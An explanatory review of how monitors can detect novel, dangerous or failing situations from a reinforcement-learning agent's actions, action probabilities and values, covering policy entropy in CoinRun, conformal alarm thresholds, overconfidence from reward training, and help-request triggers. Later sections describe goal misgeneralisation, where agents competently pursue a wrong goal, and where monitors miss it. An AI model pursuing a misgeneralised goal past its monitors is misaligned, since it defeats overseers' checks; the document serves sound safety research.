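# Detecting risky or unfamiliar situations from a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour

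## Novelty, danger and what can be read from a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Conditions after training often differ from those during it, and Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a trained agent is not guaranteed to behave properly under new conditions. Its performance can fall, or its behaviour can become unsafe, without visible warning.

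Engineers can add a component that estimates how uncertain the agent's predictions are. They can also watch the agent for odd actions, evenly split choices or falling value estimates, which may reveal that it has met something new or hazardous. How far watching the agent can replace the added component depends partly on what "new", "hazardous" and "uncertain" mean, and the three are easy to confuse.

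As an example, a robot delivers parcels in an office building. At each moment, the robot and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the robot's position, its battery charge and the people in the corridor. Cameras and wheel sensors give the robot an observation of that state, and it picks one of four actions: forward, left, right or wait. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A delivery earns 10 points, a fall down the stairs loses 100, and any other move loses 1.

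The policy is the trained rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Those probabilities make up the action distribution: at a junction, perhaps 0.9 for right, with the rest spread over the other three. Many agents also learn Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for a little less. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard relation:

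Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is the average over the states s′ and actions a′ that may follow. Let γ = 0.9. If turning right puts the robot one move from a delivery, Q(right) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If turning left means three ordinary moves before the delivery, Q(left) = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A critic is a similar function that estimates future reward from the state alone. Both are learned by fitting a neural network to experience, so their estimates are unreliable in states the agent never visited.

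### Three things an alarm can mean

An alarm from the delivery robot might mean that the situation is new, that it is dangerous, or that the robot is about to fail, and any of these can be true without the others.

A delivery robot might work exactly as before after someone repapers a corridor, even though every camera image is now unlike anything in its training. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found real cases of this kind with SmolVLA, a small robot policy that learned by imitating demonstrations. Mild noise on the camera images raised the novelty score of a detector attached to the wrist camera, but they observed no loss of success. Across the disturbances they applied at the start of a run, novelty and harm were quite strongly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.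 Yet among the changes that their best detector caught almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others lowered it to zero. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also worked with imitation-trained robots and criticise pure novelty detectors for raising an alarm in any new situation, including those the policy can handle.

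The robot has passed the stairs thousands of times without falling, so they are not novel and there is no particular reason to expect a failure. They are still dangerous, because a wrong move there would lose a lot of reward. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this danger as criticality, which is the expected total reward if the agent follows its policy, minus the expected total if it takes random actions for the next n steps and then returns to its policy. Let n be 1. In an open corridor, the four actions might be worth 8, 7, 7 and 6 points. The average is 7, so the criticality is 1. At the top of the stairs, they might be worth 8, 6, 6 and −100. The average is −20, so the criticality is 28. The paper gives the example of the video game Pong, where the direction of the paddle hardly matters while the ball is far away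 but decides the point when the ball is close. Criticality misses any harm that the reward leaves out, so a crowded lobby has low criticality if the robot loses no points for bumping into people.

An agent can fail in a situation that is neither unfamiliar nor especially dangerous. A robot may let a parcel slide off its tray in the office where it trained, through bad luck or because its policy was never good at that turn. Chance alone can account for much of the variation in success. After Keller and colleagues had trained their policy on some demonstrations of every task, 44% of it came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting situation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of failure: erratic behaviour, which can knock things over and which a monitor should catch quickly, and runs in which the policy stays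 consistent but makes no progress.

The three often occur together. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, when the road both looks new and is more slippery. This overlap makes detectors harder to test. If the agent fails in every new situation in the test, a good score cannot show whether the detector picked up the novelty or the failure.

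Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes in what the agent observes, such as a smudge on the robot's lens, from changes in how the environment works, such as a freshly waxed floor. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also allows for changes in the reward, as when parcels must go to reception instead of to people's desks. The waxed floor is hard to detect from behaviour because, if it looks the same as before, a policy that acts on the current observation alone gives the same action probabilities as before, at least until the first skid puts the robot somewhere unusual.

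### Explicit uncertainty, and why many policies lack it

Uncertainty has two sources, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrate with a die. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Nobody can predict the throw of a fair die, however long they study it. Epistemic uncertainty, which novelty detection needs to measure, comes from lack of experience and shrinks with more of it. Somebody who does not know whether the die is fair has epistemic uncertainty. The delivery robot has aleatoric uncertainty about how long it will wait for the lift and epistemic uncertainty about the layout of a new wing.

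The usual way to estimate uncertainty from lack of experience is to train several networks separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. In a familiar corridor, five networks might estimate the Q-value of "forward" as 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.02. In a new wing, where no experience constrains their estimates, they might give −5, 2, 4, 8 and 11, with a variance of 30. Dropout sampling takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. It runs that network many times, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and treats the results as an ensemble's predictions. Charpentier and colleagues note that dropout's uncertainty estimates provably need not shrink as data accumulate, and that neither method guarantees meaningful estimates on extreme inputs.

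A variance of 30 is also not a probability. A confidence score is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For example, about 80% of the deliveries it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Whether calibration matters depends on the decision. A supervisor with time to check one delivery in ten only needs to rank them by risk, and an uncalibrated score may do that well. But suppose the robot loses 2 points for stopping and 100 for failing. It should then stop whenever the chance of failure exceeds 2%, and a ranking alone doesn't show which deliveries exceed 2%.

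Many trained policies provide none of this. A deep Q-network, a common type of agent that learns Q-values, outputs a single number per action. Charpentier and colleagues add that policies from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts action probabilities directly, are provably overconfident on extreme inputs when they use standard networks. When PPO controls a robot through continuous quantities such as motor torques, the spread of its action distribution does not depend on the observation, according to *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With this form of PPO, the distribution is equally wide in the familiar corridor and the new wing, so its width cannot be used to tell them apart.

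Bayesian methods have the strongest theoretical basis of any family of uncertainty estimates, but they have been adopted slowly, which *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) attributes to their added complexity and computation. Keller and colleagues point out that an ensemble of robot policies also adds work, because engineers must train every extra member, retrain it whenever the deployed policy changes, and run it each time they want a score.

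Even a good uncertainty estimate can be a poor novelty detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features that separate the two, yet be undecided about a blurry picture of an ordinary car. The same problem applies to policies, because their action probabilities are fitted to choosing actions, not to recognising whether a scene is new.

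### What a monitor can see

A monitor is a separate program that watches an agent as it runs and raises alarms. What it can detect depends on which parts of the agent it can access. With the actions alone, it could detect that the delivery robot keeps turning back on itself, which would also be visible on video. With the action probabilities, it could also detect that left and right are almost equally likely in a place where one is normally much more likely, even if the robot still goes the usual way. With the learned values, it could detect that one action at the stairs is valued 108 points lower than another. The deepest access is to the policy's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside its network.

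Behavioural signals are those computed from an agent's actions, action probabilities, learned values or requests for help, with no added uncertainty model. Detectors that use hidden states are usually not behavioural, because they need an extra model of what normal hidden states look like. The extra model does not always improve detection much. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a standard detector did barely better than chance.

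*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the trade-off between efficiency and independence. A detector built from the model's own features is efficient, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's. A separate algorithm provides an independent check but adds overhead. Behavioural signals also depend on the model, so if the network represents the new wing as a familiar corridor, its actions, probabilities and values will all reflect that error.

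Monitors that sample the policy repeatedly fall between reading behaviour and measuring explicit uncertainty. Many recent robot policies generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, without giving its probability. Römer and colleagues therefore draw a batch of chunks for the same observation and estimate their entropy, which is low when the samples cluster tightly around a few distinct options and high when they spread out without clear clusters. Variance would be misleading here because it would also be high when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and is certain how to do either. The procedure resembles an ensemble or dropout, which compare different networks, but it draws every sample from one unaltered network, so the score reflects the distribution of actions that this network learned to produce.

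The entropy of one policy's samples can correlate with the policy's ignorance for a while without measuring it, as results from Keller and colleagues show. Before their policy had seen demonstrations of seven of the ten test tasks, this entropy score ranked the tasks fairly well by how many demonstrations each had (a rank correlation of 0.64). Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while disagreement between two separately trained policies still had a correlation of 0.82.

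### Recognition by the agent, inference by an observer

Saying that an agent recognises novelty should mean that it changes its behaviour appropriately, for example by slowing down, taking a safer route or asking for help. Saying that an observer can infer novelty from the agent is a weaker claim. In the new wing, the probability of the robot's most likely action might drop from 0.97 to 0.60, which a monitor can easily detect, while the robot keeps driving at full speed. The robot might also start spinning on the spot, which is easy to notice but does not help it handle the unfamiliar situation.

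Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the stronger claim with a simple task. Their agent saw images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten of them named a digit, earning 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong. The eleventh served as a request for help and always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing. No digit was correct for these, so asking for help was the sensible choice, but an agent that took the action with the highest predicted reward asked less than 2% of the time.

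Explicit uncertainty can also help on the same task. The researchers trained many reward networks and optimised a policy against the worst case among 20 of them at a time. When they optimised for one clothing image at a time, the policy asked for help on 89% of the images, compared with 2% for ordinary digits. A single policy optimised for all the clothing images asked for help on 29% of them.

### From a score to an alarm

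Whatever signal a monitor uses, someone must choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more trouble but also produces more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal or successful cases in which the monitor raises an alarm.

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from held-out normal runs. Suppose the monitor counts how often the delivery robot reverses direction on each trip. On 19 normal trips the sorted counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 11. The operator will tolerate false alarms on 10% of normal trips. The standard rule, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes, takes as the threshold the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of runs and α is the tolerated rate. Here the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th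 count is 7, so the monitor raises an alarm at 8 or more reversals.

If a new trip is of the same kind as the other 19, and there are no ties, its count is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the counts are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the 18th old count only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance. Ties can only lower that chance. For a tolerance of 1%, the operator would have to use the 20th of 19 old counts, which does not exist, so at least 99 old trips would be needed.

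The guarantee holds only if new runs are of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use one score per run because successive moments within a run depend on each other. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or changed surroundings invalidate the guarantee. For example, new wallpaper could push every run's score over the threshold. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many abnormal runs the monitor will miss. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead limit the share of unsafe situations that pass without an alert. Their approach relies on a simulator, and a stricter limit on misses can cause more false alarms.

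AUROC describes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if five new normal trips have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 reversals and four trips in the new wing have 4, 6, 9 and 12, the abnormal trip has the higher count in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85. But a monitor that flags trips with more than 7 reversals catches only two of the four abnormal trips. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all four but also flags two of the five normal trips. When abnormal trips are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 4 trips in 1,000 are abnormal, a monitor that catches half of them with a 10% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms and 2 correct ones.

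An AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a tester introduces a fault partway through and compares the scores before and after it, this rise counts as detection. Comparing each score with one from the same time step of a fault-free twin run avoids the problem. On a simulated lunar lander, this lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Under the before-and-after comparison, 8 of 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that contained none. The same comparison would mistake normal behaviour for a fault in a delivery robot that always reverses more towards the end of a trip, where the desks are close together.

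## Uncertain action choices as a sign of novelty in the game CoinRun

When a policy outputs a probability for every action, a monitor can measure how evenly it spreads them. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed this measure as a test for unfamiliar states. Their detector, PEOC, needs no extra model and no extra training. It computes the entropy of the action distribution in the current state and raises an alarm when the entropy is high:

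H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In a familiar corridor, the delivery robot might give its four actions probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of about 0.17 nats. In a new wing, it might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of about 1.28 nats. This is close to the maximum of 1.39 nats, which occurs when all four actions are equally likely. An alarm threshold of 0.6 nats would separate the two places.

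PEOC assumes that good behaviour is mostly non-random. Training therefore has to lower the entropy in states the agent visits, but doesn't have to lower it in states the agent never visits. If every visited state had lower entropy than every unvisited one, some threshold would separate them perfectly, but Sedlmeier and colleagues expected the two groups to overlap in practice.

One reason to expect overlap is that entropy can be high for harmless reasons, such as indifference between equally good actions. Suppose a corridor loops around a courtyard and both ways round are equally short. The robot may settle on probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives 0.69 nats and sets off the alarm, even if it has passed the spot a thousand times.

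Entropy can also be low in places the agent has never seen. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that makes "forward" more likely in one corridor usually makes it more likely in others, including corridors the agent has never entered.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past chasms, obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. The coin was at the far right in both the training and test levels, so whatever the agent had learned about heading right still applied. Later experiments moved the coin.

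Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four levels for 2.5 million steps. They did this 40 times with different levels and kept the 8 policies whose reward reached the game's maximum. For each policy, they collected game images from the four training levels, labelled familiar, and from freshly generated levels, labelled out-of-distribution. Each test set held about 20,000 images, half of each kind.

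These labels are crude because a stretch of flat ground in a new level counts as unfamiliar even if it looks much like one in a training level, and the labels don't record whether the agent was in any trouble there. We therefore can't expect any detector to score close to 1.

The abstract describes PEOC as highly competitive with state-of-the-art detectors, but that result comes from a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 training updates. In the eight runs, this early copy had a median AUROC of 0.74 (range 0.71 to 0.78). The fully trained policy, which is the version people would want to deploy, had a median of 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76). Three other detectors, trained on the familiar images without using the policy, also had higher medians than this, at 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69.

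The early copy's better score is also weak support for the idea behind PEOC. After one update, the agent had played for roughly 17,000 steps and was far from its final skill, so decisiveness gained by learning to play well can't explain why its probabilities differed between old and new levels. An operator would also have to run the early copy beside the real agent purely as a detector, which is much closer to adding a component than to reading the agent's behaviour.

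Entropy fell during training, which confirms only half of the paper's hypothesis, although the paper treats it as confirming the whole. The other half is that entropy stays higher in unvisited states, but a median AUROC of 0.63 suggests that it fell nearly as much in those states.

### Why the finished policy was a worse detector

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers first learn general features of the game's images, which happen to be good for telling old levels from new ones, and that later training concentrates on features that matter for reward. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

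Research on classifiers gives it some indirect support. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) found that image classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better midway through training than at the end, even though they are less accurate at that point. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), training text classifiers for longer harmed detection in all but one combination of method and model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point, but got worse when more advanced training methods raised accuracy above the standard baseline.

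A decline late in training therefore seems common. But none of these results show that narrowing features cause it, and a best point midway through training differs from a best point after one update out of 150.

A later experiment with PPO agents suggests a different cause, which is the way a policy network turns its raw action scores, called logits, into probabilities. The network exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 10, 5.4, 5.4 and 5.4 give probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and so do logits of 6, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4. This step therefore removes any difference in the overall level of the logits between familiar and unfamiliar states.

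In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) wanted a trained agent to advise a new one only in states the trained agent knew. In one test, the adviser had learned to reach a goal in the upper-left room of a small four-room grid world, but the new agent's goal was sometimes in the lower-right room. Entropy failed to separate the states where the adviser's experience applied from those where it didn't.

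An energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, did better. It is about 10.03 and 6.03 for the two sets of logits above. Deng and colleagues argue that it tends to rise in visited states because each update raises the logit of a good action while lowering the others, and the largest logit dominates the sum. They add that this guarantees nothing about states the agent never visited, whose scores may overlap with those of familiar states. They separated familiar from unfamiliar states much more sharply by also training the adviser to give low scores to a sample of unfamiliar states, which requires deciding in advance what unfamiliar states look like.

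If the same holds in CoinRun, the trained network may still have contained information about novelty that its action probabilities did not. The explanation that the network's features narrowed would then be incomplete. However, a grid world with neatly coded objects is a much easier test than a game the agent sees as pixels.

Some of the eight policies may also have coped well with the new levels, and a policy that copes well would be expected to put most of its probability on a few actions. Sedlmeier and colleagues raise this as an open question, and say it would be extremely valuable to separate states the policy generalises to from states where it can't. Entropy might be better at separating these states than at detecting new levels, which is what they used it for. Testing this would require comparing entropy with success or failure in the new levels, instead of with whether a level is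 new.

For robots with continuous actions, action choices can be more uncertain in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones. Deng and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on one task, such as opening a window, and then looked at states from a second task, such as closing it. Their policy set the spread of its actions separately for each state, unlike the common form of PPO, which uses a fixed spread. The spread was wider in the familiar states and at the minimum allowed in the unfamiliar ones, so a detector that treats a wide spread as a sign of novelty would have flagged the familiar task.

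The proposed explanation is that updates widen the spread wherever many different actions work, and that updates happen only in visited states. This explains the wide spread in familiar states but not the narrow spread in unfamiliar ones. Every spread started at twice the minimum, so it must have shrunk in states where no training took place.

### Why an unfamiliar input might raise entropy at all

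A policy isn't necessarily undecided in states it wasn't trained on. The network computes action probabilities for any image, and they could just as well strongly favour one action. The best available reason to expect indecision comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant value. That value is close to the optimal constant solution, the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

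Suppose the delivery robot learned by imitating a human driver who went forward 40% of the time, right 30%, left 20% and waited 10%. A network that received no information about its surroundings would do best to output these shares as its action probabilities, which have an entropy of 1.28 nats. If the robot's probabilities drift towards these shares as its surroundings get stranger, their entropy should climb towards 1.28.

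Kang and colleagues saw the drift on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions. They measured how much each test set differed from the training data by how easily a simple classifier could tell the two apart. The more a test set differed, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

The researchers' explanation is that the features of an unfamiliar input shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along those. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so the multiplication makes them smaller than those of a training input. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The researchers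 also calculated the network's output when the features reaching a late layer are zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. They proved a version of the shrinkage for a simplified kind of network.

If the robot's biases alone produce the driver's shares, and the features of a familiar corridor add 4 to the logit for "forward", the probability of "forward" is 0.97 and the entropy is 0.15 nats. If a strange corridor halves the features, they add 2, the probability falls to 0.83 and the entropy rises to 0.62 nats. With no features left, the entropy reaches 1.28 nats. New CoinRun levels contain the same kinds of obstacles and enemies as the old ones, so the features may hardly shrink, which would be consistent with the finished policy's poor score.

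The paper describes some exceptions to the drift. When the researchers altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the images produced the drift, but adding speckled noise moved the estimates away from the constant. The network gave higher ages to noisier faces, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. A strange input can therefore produce a more extreme output if it happens to resemble something meaningful.

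How far the outputs drift also matters. Kang and colleagues built an agent that predicts the reward of each choice and picks the highest. It scored 1 point for choosing the correct class out of ten, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as the images got stranger. The digit-naming agent that was shown clothing also chose by predicted reward, but it rarely asked for help.

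The payoffs may explain the difference. A blind guess among ten classes is worth −3.5 points in the first task and 0.1 in the second. If a confident prediction of 1 point moves halfway to the value of a blind guess, it becomes −1.25 in the first task, which is worse than abstaining. In the second task it becomes 0.55, which is still better than the 0.25 for asking for help.

Kang and colleagues left multistep problems to future work, including policies trained by imitation, by learning Q-values and by adjusting action probabilities directly. Agents trained on reward may not become more uncertain in unfamiliar levels, because the best policy for earning reward without using observations often repeats a single action, so its entropy is zero. In CoinRun, that policy might be something like always running right. An agent that drifted towards it in unfamiliar levels would look more decisive.

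A follow-up with language models supports this. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also earned −3, the model increasingly guessed at random as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained instead. A random guess earns −1.75 points on average, so each behaviour was the better choice under its rewards when the model didn't know the answer. But a model that almost always abstains on unfamiliar questions has low entropy on them, so PEOC would score the least familiar questions as the most familiar.

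This setting is still quite different from a game, since each question took a single decision. The researchers also measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on a question before this training, so a question could count as unfamiliar just because it was hard. The model learned its default from the unfamiliar questions in its training data, and an agent that masters all four of its training levels may have had few such examples to learn from.

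### What reward training does to action probabilities

Even in familiar states, the probabilities a reward-trained policy gives its actions may not reflect how likely those actions are to be right. Suppose that turning right is correct at 70% of the junctions that look the same to a robot, and turning left is correct at the other 30%. A network trained to imitate correct turns has the lowest loss when it gives "right" a probability of 0.7. A network that earns 1 point per correct turn and chooses "right" with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p on average. This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy gives "right" a probability of 1 even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

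In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for language models that earn reward for correct answers. They conclude that the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer. This is slightly too strong, because a policy can also spread its probability over several correct answers without losing reward, as the robot does at the courtyard. They also note that a network's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, so complete confidence on a training example extends to similar inputs, where the answer may be wrong. This makes mild novelty, such as a new level of the same game, harder to detect.

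PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from becoming completely certain but doesn't restore the link between certainty and correctness. In the example, if the bonus is the entropy times a weight β, the best policy has log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.4/β. A weight of 0.1 gives p = 0.98 and a weight of 0.5 gives p = 0.69. The second value is close to 0.7 only because of the choice of β, which engineers make for other reasons, such as encouraging exploration.

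Two papers on language models appear to disagree on whether all reward training has this effect. Both discuss PPO and a popular related method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO makes models overconfident while PPO leaves them well calibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that both methods cause overconfidence.

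They measure different things. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the model's action is to state a probability, for example that reducing a gene's activity will have a strong effect on a cell. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This reward is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one, so a method that simply maximises reward should produce calibrated probabilities.

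On the gene data, PPO's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 29 for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced GRPO's gap to about 4 points as well.

A small example shows why dividing by the standard deviation does harm. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group consists of two answers, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 answer scores 0.25 higher if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these gaps favour 0.7 by 0.33 to 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so only the frequencies matter, and 0.9 is favoured because it scores higher 70% of the time.

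Xie and colleagues instead measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer, and their reward depends only on whether the answer is right. As with the robot at the junction, this reward favours certainty, and PPO has no advantage over GRPO. The two results are compatible because a model that PPO has trained to state "70%" may produce that statement with a probability close to 1, so its statement is calibrated while its action distribution has almost no entropy. PEOC uses the action distribution, so the argument about right-or-wrong rewards is the one that applies to it.

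The evidence for that argument is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Xie and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but not with PPO, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 16.3 to 13.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the model getting more answers right. Their starting model had already had reward training, so the experiment can't show what such training does to a model that has had none. Ma and colleagues saw a clearer change when they trained a different model with GRPO. Its average confidence on a set of mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased.

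Overconfident probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers. After GRPO, the confidence of Xie and colleagues' model separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, the same as before GRPO. But the differences in confidence had become tiny. On one set of yes-or-no questions, confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of ten equal groups of answers, while accuracy in those nine ranged from 72% to 99%.

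This makes thresholds hard to use. Xie and colleagues let their starting model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from only 25% to 31%. After further training on correct answers, without rewards, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

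## When an agent asks for help in changed game levels

When Sedlmeier and colleagues measured entropy in CoinRun, the coin lay at the far right of every level, old or new. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In the test levels, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the wall.

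This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. For example, if every recipient sat at the far end of a corridor during training, a delivery robot might learn either to take parcels to the recipient or to drive to the end of the corridor, since both would earn full reward. If a recipient then moved to a desk halfway along, a robot that had learned to drive to the end would go past them.

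Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. On simulated paths in a grid world, the probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 both for paths to the true goal and for paths to where the goal used to be. It was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random before finding a familiar route. A monitor that checks only whether an agent moves purposefully would therefore miss goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

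An agent can move purposefully and still be uncertain about which action to take, though. If its action probabilities became more evenly spread when the coin appeared in the wrong place, a monitor could call for help before the agent ran past the coin.

### Asking for help by threshold

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two PPO agents. The weak agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with moved coins, generated from 1,000 random seeds. At each step, it requested help if a number computed from its action distribution crossed a threshold, and the expert then chose the action for that step only.

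The weak agent has no action for requesting help. A rule outside its policy triggers the requests, so they show what an observer can infer from the agent, not that the agent recognises a problem.

The researchers tried five triggers for requesting help: high entropy, a low probability or a low logit for the most likely action, and a low probability or a low logit for the action the agent sampled. They took the thresholds from the training levels. For example, they recorded the probability of the most likely action at every step and used the 20th percentile as a threshold, so that the trigger would fire on 20% of training steps.

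In the test levels, the rule also triggered on close to 20% of steps, and the rates matched at other percentiles too. This counts against using the rule to detect novelty, because an agent that was less certain in the changed levels should have triggered it more often there. An operator who set a threshold for 10% false alarms would have seen alarms on about 10% of steps in the changed levels too. The comparison isn't exact, since the expert's actions affect which states the agent visits.

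The value of a supervisor's time varies between applications, so Trinh and colleagues did not include a penalty for asking for help in the reward. They plotted average reward against the share of steps with help, which allows a fair comparison between methods that ask equally often.

All five triggers beat the weak agent playing alone, even when the agent requested help very rarely, and there were no significant differences among them. But most requests came when the agent had already reached the right-hand wall, and few came when it met the coin.

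Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent never learned to act decisively at a wall without a coin, because training levels had the coin there and ended as soon as the agent reached it. An agent stuck at the wall also stays there until time runs out, so the rule has many chances to trigger.

Late requests for help are hard to use. The expert can take a step back towards the coin, but the weak agent regains control on the next step and will probably head right again unless the rule triggers another request.

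A rule that requests help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than all five triggers at equal request rates. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, including the part before the agent passes the coin.

The timing of an agent's requests for help can matter a lot, even when the overall rate is the same. Suppose the agent will collect the coin if the expert acts on at least one of the five steps before it. If the agent asks at random on 20% of steps, the chance of this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A trigger might also fire on 20% of all steps, but mostly at the wall and on only 2% of the five steps before the coin. The chance is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

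Some help from a better player is likely to raise the weak agent's score whenever it comes. A useful trigger for requesting help therefore has to lead to higher scores than random requests do, not just higher scores than the weak agent gets alone.

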